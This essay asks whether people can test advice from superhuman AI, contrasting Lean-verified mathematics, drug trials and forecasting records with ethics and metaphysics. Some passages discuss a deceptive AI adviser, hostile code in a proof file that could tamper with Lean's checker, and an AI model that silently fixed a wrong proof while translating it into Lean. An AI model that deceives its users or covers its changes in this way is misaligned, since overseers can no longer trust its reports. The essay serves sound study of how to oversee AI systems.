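# Can superhuman AI advice be tested? Science and mathematics compared with ethics and metaphysics

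## What it takes to check advice from a system that knows more than you do

Superhuman advice is a claim or recommendation from an AI system that its human users could not have produced and may be unable to follow. It raises a harder version of an old problem in epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge: how can a non-expert tell whether to believe an expert? Many writers think people can solve this problem for scientific and mathematical advice, because experiments and proofs test a claim no matter who made it. They tend to think nothing comparable exists for ethics or for metaphysics, the philosophical study of what exists and what it is fundamentally like.

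Suppose a charitable foundation consults an AI system that outperforms every human specialist, and the system makes three claims. The first is a theorem about prime numbers, with a proof several thousand pages long. The second is that a new drug slows a degenerative nerve disease. The third is that creating a happy person makes the world better, even if nobody else gains. This is a principle in population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people exist. The system gives its reasoning for all three claims, but nobody at the foundation can follow any of it.

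For the theorem, the staff could ask for a machine-checked proof, which is written in a formal language and verified step by step by a program. They would not have to understand the proof, but someone would have to check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. For the drug, they could pay for a trial that gives it to half the patients at random and a placebo to the rest. They could then see which group declines faster without knowing why the drug works. The principle is harder to check. The staff could ask whether it fits their own judgements about particular cases, or consult philosophers, who disagree about it. But if the principle were false and the foundation spent its money on bringing more happy people into existence, it is hard to say how anyone would discover the mistake.

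### Two places to aim a check

An external check tests whether a claim is right without relying on the adviser's word or on the user already sharing its view. The drug trial is an external check because a doctor who expected the drug to fail has to accept the same patient counts as one who expected it to work. Asking the system to explain itself is not, because the user would still be relying on the system's word. Asking whether the happy-people principle sounds right is not an external check either, because someone with badly mistaken moral views will find true principles implausible and false ones attractive.

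The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* describes how relying on one's existing views can go wrong in a domain where it takes expertise to recognise expertise. People in such a domain pick advisers who match the judgement they already have. Those with fairly reliable judgement may pick well, but those with poor judgement pick bad advisers, who make their judgement worse. This can happen to people who are neither lazy nor dishonest.

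An output check judges the claim itself, while a process check judges the reliability of the source or method that produced it. The distinction comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025), an essay on whether AI systems could take over research on keeping AI systems safe. In his example, a reader of a string theory textbook can check the output by working through the physics, or check the process by looking into the authors' reputations and the peer review.

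Most real checking combines the two, and it becomes less reliable when the source is superhuman. In another of Carlsmith's examples, a detective hears a suspect give a detailed, consistent account of the night of a murder. The detective believes it, partly because few people could invent so much detail without slipping up. The detail is therefore evidence only if we assume the suspect couldn't do this either, and a superintelligent suspect could. Likewise, a clear and coherent case for the happy-people principle is weak evidence when it comes from a system that could have made an equally clear case for the opposite. The drug trial avoids this problem as long as people other than the adviser run it, since a patient's decline does not depend on how persuasive the adviser is.

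### Checking and finding

People can often check the work of a system far more capable than they are, because some answers are much easier to check than to find. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of factoring the product of two 1,000-digit primes. Finding the primes is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of sudoku, where a solver has to try many candidates but a checker only has to see that no digit repeats in any row, column or box. Wei also notes that people can make checking easier by preparing for it. For instance, reading unfamiliar code for errors is tedious, but someone with a good set of test cases can quickly check whether the code works.

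Checking an answer can be as hard as finding it, or harder. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, as Wei notes, and a new diet takes one sentence to propose and years to test. The foundation's drug is like the diet. In the theory of computation, anyone can write a program that eventually halts, but no general procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will halt. Solutions to factoring problems and sudoku are easy to check because these problems belong to NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can verify quickly. Nobody has shown that answers to questions in population ethics can be checked so easily.

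Some evidence suggests that AI systems themselves are better at checking solutions than at finding them. *Hard2Verify* (2025), which tests how well models check solutions to difficult mathematics problems, had three models grade their own solutions step by step and compared their grades with human annotators' verdicts. The models consistently graded a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. A model that approved every step would have scored the same on both measures, so the models must have rejected more incorrect steps than correct ones. But the annotators could judge all of this mathematics, and the result may not hold for mathematics they couldn't judge.

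Philosophy may have a similar gap. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, observes that it is easier to see that Derek Parfit, a leading figure in population ethics, does very good philosophy than to do philosophy at his level. But people can recognise skill without recognising truth. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that the ideal Kantian, who grounds morality in duty, might be no better or worse a philosopher than the ideal utilitarian, who grounds it in welfare. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a paper on training AI models for tasks that have no exact check, makes the same distinction statistically. Selecting outputs by an approximate judgement of quality raises their expected quality but does not guarantee that a given output is correct.

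For the foundation, whether its staff can check the advice without the adviser matters more than how much easier checking is. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) raises the concern that AI can perform the whole cycle of research, including the checking and criticism that would otherwise expose its errors, whereas earlier tools automated particular steps and left people to judge the results. If one system designs the drug, runs the trial and analyses the data, the trial report is not an independent check on that system's advice.

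### The argument in four steps

The case for treating scientific and philosophical advice differently runs as follows.

1. Relying on advice that one cannot assess requires an external check on the claim or on its source.
2. Science and mathematics supply such checks.
3. Ethics and metaphysics do not.
4. So distrust of superhuman philosophical advice need not extend to superhuman scientific advice.

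The conclusion is modest, since someone who accepts it can still refuse to believe that an untested drug works. It also concerns only distrust that comes from the lack of a check. If the foundation distrusted the system's ethical advice because it suspected deceit, it would have the same reason to distrust the system's claims about the drug.

In support of premise 1, *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) warns that blind deference could leave people over-reliant on systems with biases or hidden errors. It recommends that users treat an AI system's verdict as part of their total evidence. On that approach, advice without a check might deserve less weight rather than outright rejection, so premise 1 may be too strict. Another possible objection is that people already depend on much that they cannot assess. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* acknowledges that few physicists can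 derive the results their instruments rely on. Premise 1 can accommodate this, because it accepts a check on the source, and the instruments have a record of working. What premise 1 rules out therefore depends on what counts as a check on a source. The researcher Carl Shulman has proposed finding out which AI systems do best on verifiable questions and then trusting them on unverifiable ones. If that kind of record is good enough, the happy-people principle could satisfy premise 1.

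Whether premise 2 holds depends on what a machine-checked proof establishes, whether experiments can test a claim when nobody follows the reasoning behind it, and how often checking fails within science. Nguyen's distinction between "obvious" and "subtle" domains is useful here. A domain is obvious if an average adult can see whether its experts succeed. Planes rarely crash, so passengers have reason to trust aeronautical engineers. A domain is subtle if outsiders have no such test, and Nguyen's candidates include two sciences, number theory and particle physics. He writes that, to his inexpert eye, a good proof in number theory looks the same as mechanically generated garbage. Outsiders can still trust a subtle field if an obvious one depends on it. Nuclear engineers rely on particle physics, and reactors and bombs visibly work. Premise 2 therefore needs some path from the physics to a result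 that ordinary people can judge, but it doesn't need them to judge the physics directly.

Ethics seems to lack such a path. Nguyen calls a domain that is both subtle and isolated a cognitive island. He presents morality as a likely example, isolated because no non-moral field appears to depend on its results. He does not argue the point at length, so his paper makes premise 3 plausible without establishing it. An opponent of premise 3 could look for observations that bear on moral or metaphysical claims, philosophical disputes that formal proof can settle, or signs by which a layperson could recognise a moral expert. The philosopher Sarah McGrath, among others, has argued that such signs are hard to find.

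The move to step 4 also assumes that people can separate the two kinds of advice. "This drug slows the disease" is a scientific claim, but "Patients should take this drug" also depends on how to weigh extra years of health against side effects, which a trial does not determine.

### Carlsmith's three classes of research

To explain why science has better checks than philosophy, Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In what he calls "number-go-up" work, they mainly look at whether a precise measure improved, such as a language model's error in predicting internet text. In "normal science" they ask fuzzier questions, such as whether an experiment was good, whether the hypothesis fits the data, and what new predictions it makes. He includes mathematics and logic here because the methods for evaluating them are strong. "Conceptual research" covers work that people can't evaluate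 by experiment or formal methods at the time. They think about it, argue, and come to a view, but no later result shows who was right. His main examples are philosophy, futurism and some kinds of political debate. The foundation's theorem and drug fall under normal science, and the happy-people principle is conceptual.

Carlsmith attributes the success of normal science to repeated contact with data and the formal methods of mathematics and logic. His comparisons within science support this better than a comparison of physics with philosophy would, because those two fields differ in many other ways. Neuroscientists have limited experimental access to the brain and make slower progress. Economists often cannot run controlled experiments, and debates in theoretical physics are harder to resolve when the theories make no testable predictions. These are his impressions of the record, not measurements,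 but they fit his explanation.

He does not claim that thinking about a question is worthless for evaluating answers. He sees real progress in ethics and politics, and notes that philosophers often agree about which work is good even when they disagree about its conclusions. His view supports a weaker version of premise 3, on which ethics and metaphysics have poor checks rather than none.

The classification does not depend on the kind of thinking that went into a piece of research. Einstein's theory of relativity was a major conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual research, because physicists could evaluate it through its predictions and its mathematics. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) makes a similar point about discovery in general, arguing that scientists have reached ideas through intuition, accidents and dreams, and that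 rigorous justification later made those ideas scientific. This is encouraging for anyone who receives superhuman scientific advice, since a claim may be as testable as any other even if nobody can understand how it was produced. Relativity is an easy case, however, because other physicists could follow the theory they were testing, whereas the foundation's staff cannot follow theirs.

Conceptual research can also become testable, as Carlsmith notes happened with some ideas about deceptive AI systems as the systems improved. He treats a forecast about 2050 as conceptual, even though everyone will be able to check it then, because the answer is not available when people have to judge the forecast.

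### Truth, knowledge and checking

Premise 3 is that ethics and metaphysics lack external checks. Whether their questions have true answers and whether anyone can know those answers are separate issues, and a position on one of the three does not settle the others.

We seem to know some things that nobody can verify. Bentham's Bulldog gives the example of stars that have receded past the edge of the visible universe. We think we know that they still exist, though no observation will ever confirm it. Specialists can also know things that outsiders cannot check, as with the number theory proofs that Nguyen could not tell from garbage. If moral knowledge is like this, the AI adviser might know that creating happy people is good, but the foundation would have no way to find out that it knew.

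People can even reach the truth without being able to tell that they have. Wei Dai, in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, compares philosophy to an idealised computer that can go back and edit its earlier output. The computer solves a problem if it eventually stops editing and its final output is correct, but an observer can never be sure that the current output is the final one. Philosophers likewise keep revising their views as new arguments come in. A proof can end a debate in mathematics, but he suggests that no fixed number of rounds may be enough to settle one in philosophy.

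Other questions may have no true answer. Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026), asks whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. He doubts that there is a single correct way to extend our moral practices to that case, though people may care a great deal about extending them in their own way. He thinks it more likely that all rational beings would converge on similar practices in science and mathematics. If the happy-people principle is like the pig case, the adviser has at best worked out what its users would endorse on reflection, rather than discovered a fact they missed.

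Moral advice might be easier to check if moral truths are facts about what we would value under idealised conditions. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that AI systems could then investigate those truths, because we can verify what people would care about in other circumstances. But whether moral truths are facts of that kind is itself a philosophical question, and the blogger thinks nobody can verify the answer.

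## What a machine-checked proof establishes

The foundation's first piece of advice was a theorem about prime numbers, with a proof that nobody there could follow. In November 2026 mathematicians were in nearly the same position. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis is a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of the primes. The proof was 17 million lines of code, and nobody had read all of it. One day later, the communities that maintain the proof assistant Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, declared full confidence that the proof was correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Whether that confidence is justified depends on what Lean checks and what people still have to check.

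### How Lean checks a proof

In Lean, every expression has a type, which records what kind of thing it is. The expression 3, for example, has the type "natural number". Statements are types too, and a proof of a statement is an expression whose type is that statement. To check a proof, Lean works out the type of the expression and compares it with the statement. Here is a very small theorem with its proof:

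```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The letters p and q stand for any two statements, and ∧ means "and". The part before := is the formal statement, which means that given a proof h of "p and q", we can prove "q and p". The part after := is the proof term, the expression that proves the statement. Here h.2, the second half of h, is a proof of q, and h.1, the first half, is a proof of p. The angle brackets join them into a proof of "q and p".

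The kernel, the small part of Lean that accepts or rejects each step, assumes that h proves p ∧ q. One rule of Lean's logic splits h into its two halves, so h.1 has type p and h.2 has type q. Another rule gives the pair ⟨h.2, h.1⟩ the type q ∧ p. This matches the theorem's statement, so the kernel accepts the proof. The pair ⟨h.1, h.2⟩ would have type p ∧ q, so the kernel would reject it as a proof even though the theorem is true.

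Instead of writing out the full proof term for a long proof, mathematicians and AI systems write shorter commands, such as an instruction to simplify an equation, and a large program called the elaborator expands them into the term. The elaborator can contain mistakes without making a false theorem pass, because the kernel checks whatever term it produces. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* compares the kernel to an auditor who can see whether a company's accounts add up without knowing its business.

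### Why the source of a proof stops mattering

Whether the kernel accepts a proof depends only on the statement, the term and the rules. A superhuman system that wanted to deceive the foundation could write a persuasive but false argument in English, and the staff might believe it. But to get a false statement past the kernel, the system would have to find an error in the kernel or in Lean's logic. Once the kernel accepts a proof, the staff can therefore rely on it without knowing anything about the adviser's record or motives, even if the adviser is hostile.

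Lean is also a programming language, so a file that contains a proof can contain other code, which runs while Lean processes the file. A hostile author could try to use that code to tamper with the checking software. To guard against this, the Lean and Mathlib communities exported the Riemann proof as data that cannot run and checked the exported version.

Before AI systems could write proofs, people had already verified proofs they did not fully understand. In 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze challenged the Lean community to check a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen, because he was not certain of the proof. According to a Lean (2026) presentation, a team led by Johan Commelin verified the proof with only minor corrections, and simplified it, without fully understanding it. The team used Lean to see what remained to be shown.

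### What people still have to trust

The kernel is software and can have bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that Lean has had some, but that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages. A bug in one version is unlikely to appear in the others, so a proof that passes all of them is safer than a proof that passes one. This doesn't help if the flaw is in Lean's logic, which all the versions share. For that reason, the communities also ran two checkers, con-leche and con-ron, which are formally proven never to accept a false proof. That guarantee assumes set theory, which most mathematicians already accept as a foundation.

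Users also need to know what the proof assumes. overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted*, an introduction to Lean for programmers, begins with the theorem that 2 = 2 and puts the word `sorry` where the proof should be. `sorry` is a placeholder that makes Lean treat an unproved statement as proved. An author can also add an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and this could even be the theorem itself. Neither is hard to detect, because Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and a leftover `sorry` shows up in the list. Most of Mathlib needs only three standard axioms, one of which lets a proof pick an object from any non-empty collection. The kernel cannot check whether an axiom is true, which matters more for a formalised philosophical argument than for a theorem about primes.

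The hardest thing to check is whether the formalisation is faithful, that is, whether the formal statement matches the intended meaning of the informal claim. Suppose the adviser claims to have proved the twin prime conjecture, that there are infinitely many primes p for which p + 2 is also prime. A faithful formal version is "for every number N, there is a prime p greater than N such that p + 2 is prime". A careless version is "for every number N, there are primes p and q greater than N that differ by at most 2". The careless version allows p and q to be the same number, so any large prime paired with itself satisfies it. It is therefore equivalent to the statement that there are infinitely many primes, which Euclid proved. The kernel would accept a short proof of it, and the foundation might mistakenly announce that the twin prime conjecture had been proved.

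Definitions can mislead readers in the same way. In Lean, subtraction on natural numbers never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and dividing a number by zero also gives 0. Readers who don't know these conventions can misunderstand a Lean statement by reading it as ordinary mathematics.

*Asking the Right Question* (2026), an essay on using formal methods to oversee AI systems, argues that checking a formal statement takes far less work than checking a proof. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, takes one line to state, while its proof takes hundreds of pages. The essay also warns that a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof. However, checking the statement can take a lot of work for loosely stated open problems. A text that Lean users discussed in February 2026 (Lean Zulip chat archive, 2026) describes attempts to have AI systems solve problems posed by the mathematician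 Paul Erdős. Many entries in the database of these problems are open-ended or easy to misread, so an expert still had to decide whether a verified proof addressed the problem Erdős meant.

### How people checked the Riemann proof

Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who has long promoted Lean, published four questions to ask about any proof described as verified in Lean. Is the statement correct? Does the code compile? Does it prove exactly that statement? Does it exploit a flaw in Lean? The communities answered all four for the Riemann proof.

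The zeta function takes a complex number, which has a real part and an imaginary part, and returns another one. It returns zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which are called the trivial zeros. The Riemann hypothesis is that every other input at which it returns zero has a real part of 1/2. Mathlib already contained a formal version, which Alpöge did not write. In words, it reads: for every complex number s, if zeta of s is zero, s is not one of the trivial zeros, and s is not 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The formal version excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there. Functions in Lean need a value everywhere, so Mathlib gives zeta a placeholder value at 1.

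That formal statement is one line long, but it relies on Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, so experts had to vet the definition as well. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that developed this part of the library. The project also included a proof of Dirichlet's theorem, a known result about primes in evenly spaced sequences of numbers. This gives some reason to trust the definitions, because a wrong definition would probably have blocked the proofs of known theorems or led to results that mathematicians knew to be false.

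Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and obtained the same exported proof. To check that it proved the right statement, the community wrote a separate file that contained only the Riemann hypothesis and drew only on Mathlib. Two independent tools then compared this statement with the theorem in Alpöge's code and found them identical. This check was needed because Lean lets users define their own notation, so a line can look like the Riemann hypothesis but mean something else.

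Several kernels checked the proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, confirmed that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems relied only on the three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Xataka reports that one independent kernel, nanoda, took 28 minutes on a machine running 80 threads. Sutherland put the probability that something was wrong at about zero.

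The machine-checked proof is strong evidence for the theorem, and it doesn't depend on Claude's or Alpöge's reliability. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as writing that he was presenting the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians, which takes longer than any computer check.

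### Proofs in ordinary prose

Mathematicians normally write proofs in prose, leave out many steps, and rely on expert readers to fill the gaps. When a proof is long, those readers may not reach a clear verdict. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the one greengrocers use for oranges. Twelve referees for a leading journal spent four years on it and said they were 99% sure it was correct. In January 2003 Hales announced a project to have a computer check the proof, and he completed it in August 2014.

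Most proofs receive much less attention. In Vice's 2019 article *Number Theorist Fears All Published Math Is Wrong*, Buzzard complained that mathematicians often accept a result because a respected senior colleague has cited it. A new proof may cite twenty papers, one of which may contain a thousand pages of dense argument that few people have checked. He thought there was only a small chance that an important part of mathematics was wrong. But his description shows that prose mathematics relies heavily on process checks, specifically on reputation. A superhuman adviser could acquire a reputation that it doesn't deserve in every case.

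Until recently, formal proof was too laborious to replace expert readers. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, calls the work excruciatingly tedious. Mathematicians measure part of the burden with the "de Bruijn factor", the length of the formal proof divided by the length of the human one, according to the computer science blog Computational Complexity (2026). AI systems have made the length much less of an obstacle. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, says in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that Buzzard had planned to spend five years formalising the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and that AI then did it in 11 days.

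AI systems are also expanding the libraries that formal proofs draw on. The company Axiom Math used AI agents to formalise the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebra and geometry. According to Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, the agents turned about 7,654 pages into 16 million lines of Lean, or roughly 2,000 lines per page. This allows people to formalise many more theorems, but it also adds many more definitions that someone has to check. A kernel can confirm that a theorem follows from these definitions, but not that a definition written by an AI agent matches the concept geometers use.

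### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result

The difference between a checked theorem and a checked paper became important in September 2026, when the AI company OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the Clay Institute's prize problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians want to know whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth always stays smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time, which they call a blow-up. The prize can be won in four ways, labelled A to D in the official problem. A and B require a proof that smooth flows last forever, while C and D require a proof that they can break down. C and D also allow an outside force to push the fluid.

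OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims C and D. Its proof describes a fluid that starts at rest and, under a smooth force, forms a vortex that shrinks and speeds up without limit while its energy stays finite. About 10,000 AI agents running an unreleased model worked on the problem at once and found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, took 17 more hours to write and verify a Lean version. OpenAI published the Lean code with a 166-page paper and said it did not intend to claim the prize.

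De Moura says that outsiders in the Lean community have since run the Lean version of the proof, which has hundreds of thousands of lines, through checkers they had built themselves, and that it passed. Three days after the announcement, the Clay Institute said that the problem had "apparently been settled" but promised an unhurried review.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the paper with the Lean code and found that the two don't match. One lemma in the paper bounds a function and its first m derivatives, which measure how quickly it changes, by using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs m + 5 derivatives, so it is a weaker result. Elsewhere the Lean code proves a different bound from the paper's, using a different argument. If another mathematician used the paper's stronger lemma, the Lean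 code would give no assurance that it was true.

For example, Bastounis and colleagues gave an AI model a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to write the argument in Lean, the model corrected the mistake without saying so and produced a valid proof. The theorem was true and the kernel correctly accepted the proof, but anyone who took the Lean code as a check on the original argument would have wrongly concluded that the argument was valid.

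This limits what the foundation can conclude from a Lean proof, but less than the paper's subtitle might suggest. To rely on a theorem, people need a faithful formal statement of it and a proof that the kernel accepts. They need a faithful translation of the argument only if they also want to rely on the prose. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong, and they accept that Lean code can show a theorem to be correct. They argue that translating mathematical text faithfully is, in general, harder than deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will halt. But that result is about a procedure that would have to work for every text, and number theorists can still agree that a particular line of Lean states the Riemann hypothesis.

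*OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that Anders Hansen, who led the comparison, thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI responded that its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, Lean has verified only one of them, and experts still need to check the prose proof.

OpenAI's result also leaves open whether a blow-up can happen without an outside force. On 20 November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, posted a 79-page paper claiming that it can. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that they had not yet released a file of numerical data that a key step depends on. Without it, nobody else can fully check the claim.

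### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts by an unreleased model. They cover 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean formalisation. For the rest, readers had only the model's prose and whatever checking OpenAI had done.

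Within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, leaving 719, because a sign error in the prose had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used. It revised 14 others to repair proofs, hypotheses and citations. The company said it had found the problems in an internal audit. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports a company representative's estimate that about half of the results were published without full verification. A kernel would reject a formal proof that contained such a sign error. But as the polynomial example shows, a paper's prose can contain a mistake even when a correct Lean proof exists.

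Expert review of so much material is slow. OpenAI consulted an independent group of mathematicians about how to publish the results, but the group did not endorse the findings (IBTimes Australia, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*). Some manuscripts may be too unclear for ordinary review. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026) describes a senior academic who tried to read the manuscript on a problem that had long interested him. He found it so unclear that he would have rejected it at once if he were refereeing it for a journal.

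An October manuscript claimed that the zeta function has no zeros whose real part exceeds 7/8. The November proof of the Riemann hypothesis establishes that this claim is true, because the hypothesis places every non-trivial zero at a real part of 1/2, and the trivial zeros are negative. The proof does not establish that the manuscript's argument is valid, so mathematicians who want to use its methods still have to check them.

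Later in October OpenAI announced three further results, including one on Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The Clay Institute's problem on this theory has two parts, and OpenAI claimed to have proved only the first, that the theory exists as a rigorous mathematical object. A committee of five physicists checked whether the Lean formalisation, of about a million lines, corresponded to the problem. On 10 November they said they were satisfied that it did, as Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports. They had published the formalisation but not the model's 1,147-page prose proof, which they did not claim to fully understand. Much as the foundation would, the committee judged the statement and relied on software to check the proof.

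### What a kernel leaves open

A kernel would accept a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis just as it accepts a proof that "p and q" implies "q and p", with no indication that one theorem is famous and the other trivial. Mathematicians judge a theorem's importance by what it connects and what follows from it. They have already done this for the Riemann hypothesis, and many published results assume it. A correct proof would remove that assumption from all of them, even if nobody understood the proof. If an AI system both proposed and proved a theorem, people would have to work out its importance without such earlier work.

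A proof doesn't have to explain anything, either. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof but had learned very little from it. James Maynard of the University of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought the paper could help the field after serious rewriting. Understanding may come later, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has already published a draft guide to the methods in the Riemann proof. But people still have to write and read such guides, and the kernel's check doesn't make that work easier.

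A machine-checked proof also cannot show that a theorem describes the physical world. Physicists trusted Yang–Mills theory before the new proof because its predictions closely match measurements. Edward Witten, a physicist who co-wrote the official statement of the Yang–Mills problem, called the proof a very important milestone but thought it unlikely to change how physicists work. The Navier–Stokes result concerns an idealised continuous fluid whose speed grows without limit. Real fluids consist of molecules and cannot move infinitely fast, so the proof identifies a point at which the equations stop describing them. If the foundation's adviser derived the benefits of its new drug from a mathematical model of nerve cells, a kernel could confirm the derivation, but finding out whether patients' nerves behave like the model would still take a trial.

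## How experiments and predictions test claims that people cannot follow

The foundation's staff can test the drug without following the adviser's reasoning, as long as they understand what the adviser predicts. The philosopher Alvin Goldman explained why this works in *Experts* (2001). He calls a statement esoteric if only experts can tell whether it is true, and exoteric if novices can tell as well. The same statement can be esoteric at one time and exoteric at another. His example is the claim that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. An ordinary person in 2000 could only guess whether this was true, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day will be able to see. If someone repeatedly gets predictions of this kind right, novices can infer that she has a way of knowing that they lack, without having to learn what it is.

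Repairs and treatments test claims in the same way. People who don't know how to fix an air conditioner can still see that a mechanic has fixed it. Goldman adds that a right answer is unlikely to be luck when a question has a huge number of possible answers. A doctor who picks the right medicine out of tens of thousands is probably relying on knowledge, and so are engineers who land a spacecraft on the moon.

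Goldman's argument sets no limit on how far ahead of the novice the expert can be, so it applies to a superhuman adviser too. But the novice has to understand the prediction. Goldman separates statements that a novice understands but can't assess from statements that a novice can't assess because the vocabulary is too technical. A novice can wait and check a predicted eclipse because everyone knows what an eclipse is. If the adviser describes its drug only in terms of unfamiliar chemistry, someone has to turn that description into a prediction about patients before the staff can check it. The prediction also has to come true or fail soon enough to be useful, and a predicted eclipse in 2130 is too late to help anyone choose an astronomer today.

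### How much a record proves

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation supports a claim. It is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means the observation is not evidence for or against the claim.

Suppose the adviser would be right 90% of the time if it were an expert and 60% of the time if it were not. Each correct prediction then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 in favour of expertise. Each wrong one has a ratio of 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25, which counts against it. If the predictions are independent, the staff can multiply the ratios. For an adviser that gets 18 out of 20 right, the result is:

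```
1.5^18 × 0.25^2 ≈ 1,478 × 0.0625 ≈ 92
```

The record favours expertise by about 92 to 1, but this ratio is very sensitive to mistakes. With 16 correct predictions it would fall to about 2.6 to 1, and with 15 it would be about 2.3 to 1 against expertise.

The odds that the adviser is an expert are the odds before it made any predictions multiplied by the ratio of 92 to 1. If one in 20 such systems is an expert, the starting odds are 1 to 19, and the record raises them to about 92 to 19, or a probability of 83%. If only one in 100 is an expert, the same record leaves the probability slightly below 50%.

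Multiplying the probabilities also requires the predictions to be independent. If the adviser made 20 predictions about which companies would gain from a cut in interest rates, one correct guess about the cut might make most of them come true. The staff would then have little more evidence than a single prediction would provide.

When a claim and its denial predict the same observations, no number of observations can show which is true. The philosopher Bertrand Russell pointed out that the world could have come into existence five minutes ago, complete with fossils and with people who remember a past that never happened. Someone who digs up a fossil has found what both hypotheses predict, so the likelihood ratio is 1. After a million fossils, it is 1 multiplied by itself a million times, which is still 1. We may have excellent reasons to think that the world is old, but fossils don't support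 that view over Russell's alternative. Some theories in physics raise the same difficulty.

### AI systems in forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments produce records of this kind. On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, and humans came third and fourth. Entrants had to forecast, among other things, the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would affect at least five people who had not been passengers on a particular ship.

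Entrants earn the most points by keeping their forecasts closest to the truth for longest. Metaculus, the platform that runs the cup, bases its scores on the logarithm of the probability each forecaster gave to what happened, and compares forecasters with one another. Suppose Ann gives an event a probability of 80% and Bob gives it 60%. If the event happens, Ann's advantage is ln(0.8 / 0.6), or about 0.29. If it doesn't, her advantage is ln(0.2 / 0.4), or about -0.69, so she falls behind. The fractions are likelihood ratios, which compare how probable each forecaster's view made the outcome. Adding the scores is therefore equivalent to multiplying the ratios, as the foundation's staff did with their 20 predictions. The rule also gives forecasters a reason to be honest, since someone who believes an event is 70% likely gets the best expected score by saying 70%.

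An AI system cannot have memorised the answers to forecasting questions, because they do not exist when it makes its forecasts. Metaculus (2026) gives this as an advantage of FutureEval, its running comparison of AI systems with human forecasters. In February its professional forecasters were still ahead, and it projected that AI systems could pass them by mid-2027. In July an analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that AI systems had reached parity with superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) explains that parity here means the institute could not statistically distinguish the two groups. The article, whose writer works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares the recent tournament results to exhibition matches and does not treat them as proof that AI systems equal human forecasters.

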